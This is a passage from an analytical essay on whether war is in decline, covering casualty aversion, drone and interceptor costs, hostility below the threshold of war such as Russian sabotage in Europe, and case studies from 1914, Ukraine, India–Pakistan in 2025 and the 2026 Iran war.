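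Fazal's finding has held up better, because Ukraine survived. Its army and foreign weapons saved it, although the norm against conquest probably helped to persuade other governments to send the weapons. The invasion is stronger evidence against Mueller's claim that aversion to war was on track to spread throughout the world. In his own account of the Second World War, Hitler was almost the only person in Germany who wanted the war, and without him it would probably not have happened. An aversion that nearly everyone shares can therefore fail to prevent a war if one ruler who commands an army does not share it.

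The rule against using force at all is weaker than the rule against annexation. Crisis Group's *Causes of Peace in an Era of Hard Power*, a 2026 briefing by an organization that works to prevent wars, describes the American interventions in Venezuela and Iran as open disregard for the United Nations Charter. Most American allies said little against the war with Iran. The only United Nations resolution on it criticized Iran for attacking Gulf states and did not mention that the United States and Israel had started the war. Crisis Group warns that such rules may remain valid in law but stop influencing powerful states. It also thinks the wars in Ukraine and the Gulf have shown the limits of military power, which could discourage others even where the law does not.

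### Who has to answer for the dead

People place a higher value on avoiding death as they grow richer. Economists measure this partly from wages. If workers demand an extra $500 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 annual risk of dying, they implicitly value one life at $5 million. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn (2004) estimated that between 1940 and 1980 this value rose in the United States by 1.5 to 1.7 percent for every 1 percent rise in income per head. At that rate, the value of a life roughly triples when income doubles. The same number of war deaths therefore costs a richer country more, even relative to its income.

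As Kant argued, casualties restrain a government only if the people who bear them can influence the decision to go to war. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. An increase from 100 casualties to 1,000 thus reduced support as much as an increase from 10,000 to 100,000. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later used polls on the war in Iraq to argue that Americans tolerate casualties much better if they expect to win. Casualty aversion is therefore more likely to end a war that is going badly than to prevent one that leaders expect to win quickly.

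Authoritarian governments differ in how far they can ignore casualties. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found that military juntas and dictators who rule personally start more disputes than democracies do, while civilian regimes in which other leaders can remove the ruler are about as cautious as democracies. Her finding qualifies Kant's argument, since a small elite can restrain a ruler without elections.

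Russia shows how many war deaths a ruler with personal control of the state can withstand. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died in nearly ten years in Afghanistan. UCDP puts deaths on the Russian side in Ukraine at 77,700 in 2025 alone, about five times as many. When Putin called up 300,000 men in September 2022, several hundred thousand people left the country. The government has since relied mainly on volunteers, many of them from poorer regions, and on prisoners. Courts have imposed prison sentences of up to fifteen years on people who spoke against the invasion.

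The Russian economist Vladislav Inozemtsev calculated in 2024 that the family of a 35-year-old volunteer who died after a year of service would receive about 14.5 million roubles in pay, bonuses and compensation. In some regions that was more than he would have earned in civilian work by the age of 60. If the families of all the 77,700 received as much, the total would be about 1.1 trillion roubles, or roughly half a percent of Russia's yearly output. That leaves out the wounded and the loss of their labour. The Russian state has to pay far more for recruits than Stalin did, so the value of life has risen there too, but the state can afford it.

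### Why governments still start wars they seldom win

States that start wars have become less likely to win them. In *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut counted how often the state that started a war won it, using 79 interstate wars between 1815 and 1991. They give success rates for wars before 1900, since 1900 and since 1945, from which the rate between 1900 and 1945 can be calculated.

| Period | Wars | Won by the state that started it |
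|---|---|---|
| 1815–1899 | 32 | more than 70% |
| 1900–1945 | 24 | about 53% |
| After 1945 | 23 | 33% |

The fall from the first period to the last is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Lebow reached a similar conclusion with a stricter test. He found that since 1648 initiators won about half of their wars militarily but achieved their political goals in only about a quarter.

Great-power wars do not fit this trend. Lindley and Schildkraut cite a 1994 study by Wang and Ray of wars involving great powers since 1495. Initiators won 74 percent of these wars in the nineteenth century and 67 percent in the twentieth, compared with between 52 and 56 percent in the three centuries before. If great powers still usually won the wars they started, they had less reason than other states to stop starting them.

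Lindley and Schildkraut treat a defeat as evidence of miscalculation, but a government may gain from a war it does not win. Egypt's president Anwar Sadat probably knew in 1973 that he could not defeat Israel, and hoped that the war would lead to negotiations over the land Egypt had lost in 1967. A falling success rate could also be a sign that higher costs deter most governments. In the bargaining model, if those costs persuade governments to settle whenever the likely winner is obvious, the wars that remain are those in which somebody misjudged.

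That explanation would also require wars to become rarer. But Lindley and Schildkraut found that states started wars at a steady rate after 1920, and concluded that governments were not learning. Their data stop in 1991, just before wars between states became rare, so they may have missed the period when governments learned.

Lebow thinks many leaders never make the calculation that premise 4 requires. He found miscalculation in nearly three quarters of the uses of force since 1945. In most of these cases, leaders ignored available information that should have warned them. They often planned only the first stage of a war and had no alternative if it failed. He thinks better decision-making procedures would help less than questioning assumptions that leaders rarely state, such as the belief that a defeated population will cooperate.

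He studied only cases in which governments used force, so he cannot say how many other governments considered the costs and decided against it. He also judged their decisions knowing how the wars ended, which makes mistakes easier to see.

Some leaders want international standing, which the usual accounting leaves out. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow argued that rising and dominant powers have been the most aggressive states because victory was the main way to gain standing. He now thinks that war no longer brings standing, and that the great powers have been among the last to realize this. By his count, the United States has used force most often since 1945, followed by Russia. In a comment on the book, Mueller notes that all but 7 of the 88 cases were in what used to be called the Third World, so most of the destruction happened far from the great powers' own cities.

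## Cheaper force and hostility below the threshold of war

Premise 5 is that nothing has offset the rising costs of force. It is false if new weapons have made force cheaper for the governments that use them, or if rivals have found ways to hurt each other with little risk of war.

### What a strike costs

A government that wanted to hit a target a thousand kilometres away once had to risk aircrews or own ballistic missiles. Drones and cruise missiles put no crew at risk, and with precise guidance one warhead can destroy a target that would otherwise take many unguided bombs. Relatively cheap systems now give weaker states this ability too. Haggag counts more than 90 countries and more than 65 non-state groups operating some kind of drone.

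In the Iran war, Iran relied heavily on the Shahed, a drone that flies into its target and explodes. By mid-March 2026, Iran had launched more than 1,475 drones and 260 ballistic missiles at targets in the Gulf, according to Small Wars Journal's *Burning Patriots, Borrowing Lessons* (2026). Defenders stopped about nine in ten, largely with Patriot missiles that cost roughly $3 million each. Bloomberg's *Iran's Missile Math* (2026) estimates that a Patriot costs $4 million and a Shahed $20,000. Estimates of the drone's price are rough, and Phenomenal World (2026) cites figures from $20,000 to about $80,000.

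| Price of the drone | Price of the interceptor | Defender's spending per dollar of drone |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $4 million (Patriot) | $200 |
| $50,000 | $3 million (Patriot) | $60 |
| $80,000 | $3 million (Patriot) | $38 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 (Ukrainian interceptor drone) | $0.02 |

The last row uses the price in Livingstone's *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (2026) for drones that Ukraine developed to hunt Shaheds, and assumes that one interceptor is enough. Neither side has kept a cost advantage for long. Russia has since built faster, jet-powered drones, which outpaced these interceptors, according to RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*. But the new drones lack the old ones' main advantage, their low price, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones*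 (2026).

These ratios also leave out the value of what the interceptor protects. Spending $3 million to save a power station is worthwhile, as long as the defender doesn't run out of interceptors. And ballistic missiles are much more expensive than drones. In the war of June 2025, Iran spent between $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion on missile strikes, while the United States and Israel spent about $1.5 billion on interceptors, according to *Burn Rate*, a study by JINSA, an American institute that favours close military ties with Israel.

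Fighting from a distance is still expensive overall. CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* puts the American bill at $16.5 billion after twelve days, though that is only about 0.05 percent of a year's American output. Remote weapons also spare the lives of the user's own soldiers, which matter more politically than the money. They therefore weaken the restraint that Kant expected from citizens who have to do the fighting.

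### Whose costs fall

Cheaper weapons do not always make war more likely. In the earlier bargaining example, A's cost of fighting was 0.2 of the prize, B's was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, and the chance of war was 25 percent. New weapons could change these costs in several ways.

| Effect of the new weapons | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 25% |
| A's cost falls by 0.1 | 0.65 | 37.5% |
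| A's cost falls by 0.1 and B's rises by 0.1 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Both sides' costs halve | 0.55 | 25% |

The risk of war is greatest when a weapon lowers the costs of war for its user without raising them for the target. If it also does the target more damage, the target concedes more often and the user gains better terms. If both sides acquire the weapon and their costs fall in proportion, the risk doesn't change. Iran's drones probably made war costlier for the United States and its Gulf partners, so the spread of drones may partly offset the advantage that remote strikes gave richer countries.

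The model treats war as a single decision, but a government can also fire a few missiles and stop. The cost of force has fallen most clearly for limited strikes like this.

### Readier to strike, slower to retaliate

Studies reviewed in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) found that American presidents, security officials and the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. The paper examines what happens when the other side shoots down a drone.

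He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played American planners during a crisis between two invented countries, one of which had just shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane. Four teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed aircraft and that all four people aboard had died. Every team had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

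All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of a split this complete would have been 1 in 35. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off".

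Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Real crises have sometimes followed the same pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

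This evidence is narrow. The drone in the game was unarmed and had killed nobody, so the game shows how a government reacts to losing a drone, not how a country reacts to being bombed by one. The players were all Americans. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a drone if they expected no retaliation.

The effect on war therefore depends on how much drones increase the number of shootdowns and how much they reduce the chance that each one escalates, and nobody has measured either. Suppose that crewed flights lead to 10 shootdowns in a decade, each with a 20 percent chance of growing into wider fighting, for an average of two escalations. If drones raise the number of shootdowns to 40 and cut the chance to 5 percent, the average is still two. If they cut the chance only to 10 percent, the average doubles to four.

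Cheap weapons also make poor signals of resolve, because a state that is bluffing would be willing to send them too. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports that some of Lin-Greenberg's players chose a crewed bomber over a similar uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both.

### The view in Qiushi

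Wu Zhicheng and Dong Zuozhuang (2026), of the Central Party School and Nankai University, argue that new weapons make governments readier to fight. Their essay on the causes of recent conflicts appeared in July 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. They write that automated weapons, remote control and AI-assisted decisions turn killing into something like a game or a set of data, so that force changes from a last resort into a first choice. They add that some governments now believe they can get in and out of a war quickly and gain a great deal at little expense.

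This belief can start a war even if it is false. Wu and Dong describe the Iran war in these terms. The United States and Israel could strike more efficiently than before, but cheap Iranian drones and missiles forced them to use up expensive defences, which they compare to smashing tiles with gold bricks.

The essay is political as well as analytical. Wu and Dong put much of the blame for recent conflicts on American attempts to preserve dominance, and they name no Chinese actions among the causes. They also state that 59 conflicts between states were under way, but that total matches counts that include civil wars. Their claim about technology does not depend on these points, but they do not measure how much the threshold has fallen.

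Wu and Dong argue that new weapons make it easier to attack weaker states, but they do not expect the same effect among the great powers. They judge that the risk of all-out conflict between great powers is still controllable on the whole because deterrence, deep interdependence and multilateral institutions restrain them.

### Safety from the largest war

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that safety from nuclear war could encourage smaller-scale violence. If two rivals are confident that neither will start an all-out war, each can risk a limited attack on the other. Scholars call this the stability–instability paradox.

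Suppose a border raid is worth 1 to the attacker. Before either side has nuclear weapons, the attacker would lose 100 in a war, and a raid has a 1 in 50 chance of starting one. The expected loss is 2, so the raid is not worthwhile. Nuclear weapons raise the loss from a war to 100,000, but they also make the victim far more reluctant to escalate. If the chance of war falls to 1 in a million, the expected loss is only 0.1, and the raid becomes worthwhile. If the chance falls only to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 10, and the raid is even less attractive than before. The paradox therefore holds only if the victim's reluctance lowers the chance of war by a larger factor than nuclear weapons raise the loss.

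Pakistan seized posts in Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, and India fought to retake them without sending its army across the line of control. This seems to fit the paradox, but the political scientist S. Paul Kapur argued that Pakistan was counting on the danger of escalation to hold India back and bring other governments in to mediate. If he is right, this danger makes small attacks between nuclear powers attractive, and the fighting may grow beyond their control.

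Atwell and Logan's finding that pairs of nuclear-armed states fight indirectly more often than other pairs also fits the paradox. However, safety from a large war only gives rivals an opportunity to fight indirectly. Britain and France have no reason to fear nuclear war with each other, yet neither sponsors rebels or saboteurs against the other.

### A higher threshold, or a line to stay beneath

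If the argument that war is in decline is right, governments have a higher threshold for violence. That should make them less likely to launch small attacks as well as wars, but it also lets their rivals do more harm without provoking a war. If Poland would go to war only after an attack that killed hundreds of people, an enemy could burn warehouses there without much fear of war.

A fall in the number of wars could therefore mean that governments have become more peaceful, or that they have learned how much hostility their rivals will tolerate without going to war. In the second case, we would expect small attacks to increase as wars become rarer, and attackers to hide their involvement and avoid killing many people. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects Russia to behave this way towards Europe, testing NATO allies' thresholds without risking direct war.

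Even if all the hostility moved below the threshold of war, the world would be better off, because a sabotage campaign kills far fewer people than a war. The shift matters for premise 5 only if the smaller violence grows into war or does comparable harm.

### Cyber operations

Cyber attacks seem a natural substitute for force because attackers can launch them cheaply across borders and deny responsibility. Stuxnet, a computer worm allegedly built by the United States and Israel and discovered in 2010, damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. It gave Israel an alternative to air strikes for a time, but Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

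Cyber attacks, though, generally seem neither to replace fighting nor to help much with it. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) summarizes a study that found that rival states mostly used cyber and military operations independently between 2000 and 2010. Hackers need a long time to find a weakness in a network, which makes an attack hard to coordinate with a battle. They can steal secrets or spread propaganda, but they cannot occupy territory. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2017) found that cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting in Ukraine and Syria.

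There may still be an indirect link. Kostyuk and Gartzke (2024), in *Fighting in Cyberspace*, found that as a country's internet access grows, it takes part in more cyber conflict and less conventional conflict. They suggest that states in an information economy have less use for territory and more for information, which is close to Gartzke's earlier argument about capitalism. But countries with good internet access also tend to be rich, so wealth may explain part of the pattern. Russia also invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though its people were well connected by then.

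Cyber operations may be more useful for ending a crisis than for avoiding a war. After Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States retaliated without killing anyone by launching a cyber attack instead of dropping bombs.

### Sabotage in Europe

Europe provides the best recent evidence on hostility short of war. A November 2026 paper by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) found that sabotage linked to Russian intelligence rose 16 percent in the year to September, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14, and incidents with explosives from 4 to 11. The shares it gives for these attacks imply that total recorded incidents of all kinds fell from about 100 to about 90, so Russian activity has apparently become more violent but not more widespread.

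Other counts cover different periods and use different rules. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague lists 151 incidents from February 2022 to February 2026. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) added 41 incidents, 29 of which had happened before the previous update, so recent figures will probably rise as investigators finish their work. Russia denies waging such a campaign.

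After European governments expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, Moscow turned to hired amateurs. According to the risk firm Dragonfly, Russian officers carried out 64 percent of the incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024 (Cole 2026, *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*). About 95 percent of the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's data had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Recruiters often began with a small payment for a simple task, then offered more money for more demanding ones. In an Associated Press report carried by Daily Sabah, officials said the campaign costs Russia "next to nothing", and most of the attacks did minimal damage.

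This sabotage grew while Russia was fighting in Ukraine, so it has accompanied a war instead of replacing one. The ICCT found that a country's support for Ukraine best explained whether Russia targeted it. The sabotage could have replaced a war with NATO only if Russia would otherwise have started one. It has not worked so far, as the IISS found no significant reduction in military aid to Ukraine, and European defence spending grew by around 12 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

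Analysts disagree about the purpose of Russia's sabotage campaign. PRIF Blog's *Not Yet War, but Peace Long Gone* (2026) describes two views. Some see the campaign as preparation for an attack on NATO, since the saboteurs study cables, ports and power grids. Others think it is the conflict itself, because Russia is too weak to win a conventional war. RUSI's *Russia is Losing* supports the second view, arguing that Russia turns to such attacks as it runs out of tanks. The evidence fits both views, and even if Russia began the campaign out of weakness, it could still use what it learned to prepare an attack on NATO.

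### How small steps add up

Between August 2024 and February 2026, drone flights in a dozen NATO countries repeatedly forced large airports to close. IISS judged it highly likely that the Kremlin was responsible. In November 2025, saboteurs blew up a railway line in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly avoided disaster. In August 2026, somebody tried to attack a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig airport with a drone. Germany blamed Russia and moved to close a Russian consulate and a cultural centre. In November, Estonia decided to close its border crossings with Russia after a suspected plot against a drone manufacturer. No government treated any of these acts as a reason for war.

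Suppose each hostile act does 2 units of harm to the target state, and a war would do 50. After 25 acts, the target has suffered as much harm as it would in a war. But the 26th act also does only 2 units of harm, and going to war would not undo the harm already done. A government that judges each act separately will therefore never fight, however many there are.

The target can do better by punishing each act a little. If the attacker gains 1 unit from an act, a punishment that takes away more than 1 unit should stop the series, provided the target always knows who was responsible. If the target can identify the attacker only one time in four, the punishment has to take away more than 4 units. Hired amateurs are therefore useful to Russia even when the police catch them, because their arrest may not reveal who hired them. German authorities recorded 320 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025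 and could rarely identify the culprits, although many of the incidents may have had nothing to do with Russia.

To stay below the threshold of war, an attacker also has to know where it is, and a saboteur cannot fully control how many people an explosion kills. Dragonfly's chief intelligence officer sees increasing signs of lethal intent. If each of about 90 incidents a year had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a massacre that a government could not ignore, the chance of at least one such massacre would be about 9 percent in a year and 36 percent over five years.

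## Wars the argument has to explain

Unlike averages over thousands of pairs of states, individual cases can show what the governments in a crisis stood to lose, whether they knew it, and why that did or did not stop them from fighting.

### 1914: war between trading partners

The countries that went to war in 1914 were among each other's best customers. Britain bought more German goods than any other country did. Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports and bought about 30 percent of its exports. More than a third of German exports in 1913 went to Britain, Russia, France and Belgium, and by 4 August 1914 Germany was at war with all four. Exports to those four countries came to about 7 percent of Germany's national income.

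Finance linked them too. British firms insured much of the German merchant fleet, and traders across Europe borrowed in London to pay for their shipments. In the last week of July those loans froze and the London Stock Exchange closed. The governor of the Bank of England begged the chancellor of the exchequer, David Lloyd George, to keep Britain out of the war.

Many people expected a short war, so ignorance of how destructive it would be explains part of what happened, but some leaders had a fair idea. At the end of July 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, warned the German chancellor that a general war would destroy the culture of almost all of Europe for decades. Yet he had argued since 1912 that if war was unavoidable it should come soon, because Russia was rearming and would be much stronger by about 1917. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising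 Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, the Yale historian Odd Arne Westad calls this reasoning "even more terrifying" than the readiness to threaten war.

Moltke faced a commitment problem, since no Russian promise could have removed his fear of a stronger Russia. But in Powell's model, no shift in power justifies a war that would destroy half the prize. Either Moltke did not believe his warning, or he cared about things the model leaves out, such as honour and Germany's rank among the powers.

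The First World War is usually read as a failure of interdependence, because the two sides fought when trade was near its peak and both stood to lose a great deal. Copeland, who holds that governments act on the trade they expect, disagrees. Germany had come to depend on imported food and ore, and he argues that its leaders expected other powers to shut them out. British Conservatives wanted a tariff wall around the empire, and Germany's trade treaty with Russia was due to expire in 1917. In September 1914 the German government drafted plans for a customs union of central Europe under its own leadership.

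The evidence for that expectation is mixed. German exports had nearly doubled since 1904, British voters had rejected the tariff party in 1906, and the United States cut its tariffs in 1913. The customs union plan dates from five weeks into the war, so it is better evidence of what Germany hoped to win than of why it fought. Pessimism about trade may have added to German fears, but Moltke's arguments were mostly about Russia's army and railways.

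In a third reading, Gartzke and the political scientist Yonatan Lupu argued in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012) that the war began among the less connected powers and that alliances drew in the others, which had settled earlier crises peacefully. Austria-Hungary had bought most of Serbia's exports until the two began a tariff war in 1906, and Serbia then found other buyers. The argument explains why the crisis began in the Balkans, but it does less to explain the role of Germany, which promised Austria-Hungary its support in early July and was not simply drawn in.

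The outbreak of war in 1914 therefore weakens premise 4 more than premise 2. War was very costly, and some of the people who chose it knew that, but they feared their position would be worse later.

### Ukraine buys less from Russia

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine went through a change similar to Serbia's. It halved its imports from Russia and bought more from the European Union. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) estimated in *Can sanctions deter wars?* how this affected the risk of a larger war, using the bargaining model they had applied to the United States and China. They based their estimate of the cost of war on the war that followed.

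| Assumed effect of war | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of workers | 1.95% | 1.38% |
| Loss of output | 31% | 0.16% |
| Fall in trade with each other | 85% | 85% |
| Fall in trade with other countries | 15% | 15% |

All the battlefields are in Ukraine, so war costs Ukraine more than twice as much as it costs Russia in absolute terms, although Russia's economy is about ten times as large. In the model, Ukraine therefore makes concessions worth about a tenth of its yearly consumption in exchange for peace.

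Buying less from Russia reduced Ukraine's wartime losses by nearly two percentage points of consumption and let Ukraine concede less. It also raised the chance that the dispute would end in war by more than five percentage points, to 6 percent in 2021. A small fall in the combined cost of war was enough to raise the risk this much because the chance of a settlement depends on the square of that cost. A 3 percent fall lowers the chance of a settlement from 100 to 94 percent, since 0.97² ≈ 0.94.

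Ukraine's choice was still reasonable. In the model, its expected loss from the dispute fell, although by less than its concessions did. Ukraine also had good reason not to depend for fuel and parts on a neighbour that had just taken part of its territory.

### Sanctions as a threat

Mayer and colleagues then asked whether other countries could have made up for this by threatening Russia with sanctions. They simulated the sanctions that Western governments adopted, treating them as a cut of about 64 percent in sales of the listed goods to Russia.

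| Sanctions in 2021 | Chance of a settlement |
|---|---|
| Only those already in force | 94% |
| 2022 package, threatened if Russia invades | 97.5% |
| 2024 package, threatened if Russia invades | nearly 100% |
| The same packages, imposed whatever Russia does | slightly below 94% |

The timing of sanctions matters because a government compares war with the peace it would otherwise have. Suppose that Western goods are worth 3 units to Russia in peacetime, and that a war would disrupt enough trade to reduce this by 1. If the West threatens to cut off the rest in response to a war, Russia would lose all 3 units by fighting. If the West has already cut off the goods, Russia would lose none. The sanctions that followed the seizure of Crimea were of the second kind, since Russia would have faced them even if it had left the rest of Ukraine alone.

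The simulated threat would have needed to raise the combined cost of war by only about 3 percent to restore the old chance of peace. Because Russia's share of that cost was the smaller one, its own cost would have had to rise by roughly a tenth.

The threat is hard to make believable. In December 2021 the G7 governments warned Russia of "massive consequences and severe cost" if it invaded, without listing them. Russia had reason to doubt the warning, because Europe needed Russian gas and had reacted mildly in 2014. Western governments took two years after the invasion to agree on the 2024 package. To threaten it credibly in 2021, they would have had to convince Moscow that they would accept costs they still refused in the first months of the war.

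Studies of past sanctions cannot establish how often threats of sanctions work, because a threat that succeeds leaves no sanctions to study. The sanctions on record mostly followed a failed threat or no threat at all.

### What the simulation leaves out

Mayer and colleagues assume in their model that the risk of war was zero in 1995. They justify this by the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders in exchange for its giving up nuclear weapons. If the risk in 1995 had been 10 percent, the same fall in cost would have raised it to about 15 percent by 2021. The increase would be about the same as from a starting risk of zero, but sanctions that merely undid the effect of lost trade would have lowered the risk only to 10 percent.

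A bigger problem is 2014, when Russia took Crimea and began fighting in eastern Ukraine. Trade between the two countries had declined only a little, and the model puts the chance of war that year close to zero.

The model also assumes Russia had knowledge that it did not have. Researchers at RUSI reported in 2022 that Russian planners had allowed about ten days to overrun Ukraine. A government expecting so short a war would not have anticipated a million casualties, and might have expected Western anger to fade before sanctions did much harm. Even a believable threat might have had less effect on its decision.

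Finally, wars in this model happen only because each leader hides how costly war would be. But Ukraine was also growing stronger, with Western training and weapons, and moving out of Russia's political reach. In July 2021 President Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. If he feared losing Ukraine for good, he faced a shift in power like the one that worried Moltke, and a somewhat higher cost of war might not have changed his mind.

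The simulation is good evidence that cutting trade with a hostile neighbour can remove a restraint on war, but weak evidence that trade would have prevented this one. The model put the chance of peace at 94 percent, so other causes have to explain most of why the war happened. The case also counts against premise 4, because Russia badly underestimated the cost of the war and kept fighting after discovering its mistake.

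The war is now in its fifth year. Talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that European and Ukrainian officials met American envoys on 4 December to prepare for a wider round, for which the parties had set no date. Russia was attacking Kyiv daily with drones and missiles.

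### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan had almost no trade to lose. India put a 200 percent duty on Pakistani goods after a bombing in Kashmir in February 2019, and Pakistan suspended trade that August. Indian exports to Pakistan were about $450 million in the ten months to January 2025, roughly 0.1 percent of all Indian exports.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May struck nine sites that it said militants used. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and for three days they exchanged drones, missiles and artillery fire. On 10 May India hit several air bases, including one near the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear forces in Rawalpindi. Pakistan fired at Indian bases, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon. By the two governments'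 counts, the fighting killed more than 70 people.

India and Pakistan disagree about why the fighting ended. American officials had been calling both governments, and President Trump claimed credit for the truce. India says Pakistani commanders asked for it directly. Pakistan depended on outside money, and the International Monetary Fund approved about $1 billion for it on 9 May. That may have given Pakistan a reason to stop, though the timing alone is weak evidence.

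Fear of nuclear war probably limited the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. India avoided military bases in its first strikes and announced that it did not want to escalate, and both air forces fired from their own side of the border. But fear of nuclear war did not prevent the strikes. After an attack in 2016, India sent soldiers on a short raid across the line of control in Kashmir. In 2019 it bombed one site inside Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it bombed many. Each response went further than the last, which is consistent with India's government becoming more confident about how much force it can use safely.

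The case supports premise 3, about how large a war can become, but weakens premise 5, about how often fighting starts. One of the ties between the two countries could also cause a future war. India suspended the 1960 treaty that divides the waters of the Indus, on which most of Pakistan's irrigated farmland depends. Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its share as an act of war.

### The war with Iran

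The United States and Iran also had little trade with each other to lose. Washington banned nearly all trade with Iran in 1995, and goods trade between the two countries was worth less than $100 million in 2024. Israel and Iran did not trade at all. Sanctions had already cut off most of what the United States could have threatened to cut off, which is also the weakness of unconditional sanctions in the Ukraine simulation.

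The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme. American and Israeli aircraft struck hundreds of targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American government gave several reasons for the war, including regime change and the killing of Iranian protesters. Stopping Iran from building a nuclear weapon is the reason that fits the theory best. A nuclear-armed Iran would be much harder to attack or coerce, and Iran had refused to let inspectors into the sites damaged by the 2025 bombing. If American leaders thought they could not trust any Iranian promise, they had a reason to fight before the balance of power changed.

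They also had some reason to expect a war that would do them little harm. The fighting in June 2025 had lasted twelve days, and Iran had not closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Iranian officials had threatened to close it many times since the 1980s without doing so. As in Fearon's account of July 1914, the warnings were easy to dismiss because they could be made whether or not they were meant.

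This time Iran did close the strait to most traffic. It also fired at American bases and at cities, airports and energy plants in the Gulf states, and several of those states struck back. Pakistan arranged a ceasefire on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed within days and the United States began a naval blockade of Iran. In mid-June the two sides signed a memorandum to end the war and lifted their blockades. The truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked merchant ships, and the United States resumed its blockade six days later.

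By August, two major diplomatic efforts had paused the fighting but produced no lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). Late that month, mediators turned to reopening the strait, and Iran agreed to draw up its conditions after a Qatari envoy visited (Elwelly and Alashray, *Iran war diplomacy turns toward reopening Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). That effort did not end the crisis. In September the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, began an offensive there, and in October they attacked Saudi Arabia with drones and missiles.

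In early December the fighting was intensifying again. Iran said several tankers had hit mines that week, and the American military said its blockade had turned back 163 ships, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. President Trump wrote that the blockade was working "without even using major force". But International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that American aircraft were bombing missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Fighting With Iran Appears to Escalate Despite U.S. Claims of Calm*, adds that American forces may have suffered more damage than Washington had disclosed, and that Iran said it was preparing to break the blockade.

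### Who pays when a strait closes

The Pentagon put the cost of the war at $48.3 billion by November, about three times the estimate for its first twelve days but only about 0.16 percent of a year's American output. The president's party lost control of Congress that month, and many observers blamed the war and the price of fuel. Kant expected citizens who pay for wars to restrain their leaders in this way, but the election came more than eight months after the war began.

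The losses to everyone else were much larger. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in November that the world market had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas since the war began, according to Russian state news agency Sputnik's *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026). The lost oil amounts to about 10.6 million barrels a day, or roughly a tenth of what the world uses. The IEA called the conflict the biggest threat to energy security in history, as Euronews' *Middle East conflict poses biggest threat to global energy security in history* (2026) reports.

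Ships avoiding the Red Sea could sail around Africa, but tankers inside the Gulf have no such detour, and pipelines can carry only part of the region's oil. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the countries that buy this oil turned out to be vulnerable, not just sensitive.

The International Monetary Fund's forecasts give a rough measure of the war's total cost. Without the war, it would have predicted world growth of 3.4 percent for 2026, according to *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities* (Gourinchas, 2026). In October it predicted 3.1 percent and warned that poor countries were the most exposed, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). The 0.3-point gap is worth about $350 billion, seven times the Pentagon's bill. The true cost could be larger or smaller because other things changed between the two forecasts,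 but most of it falls outside the United States.

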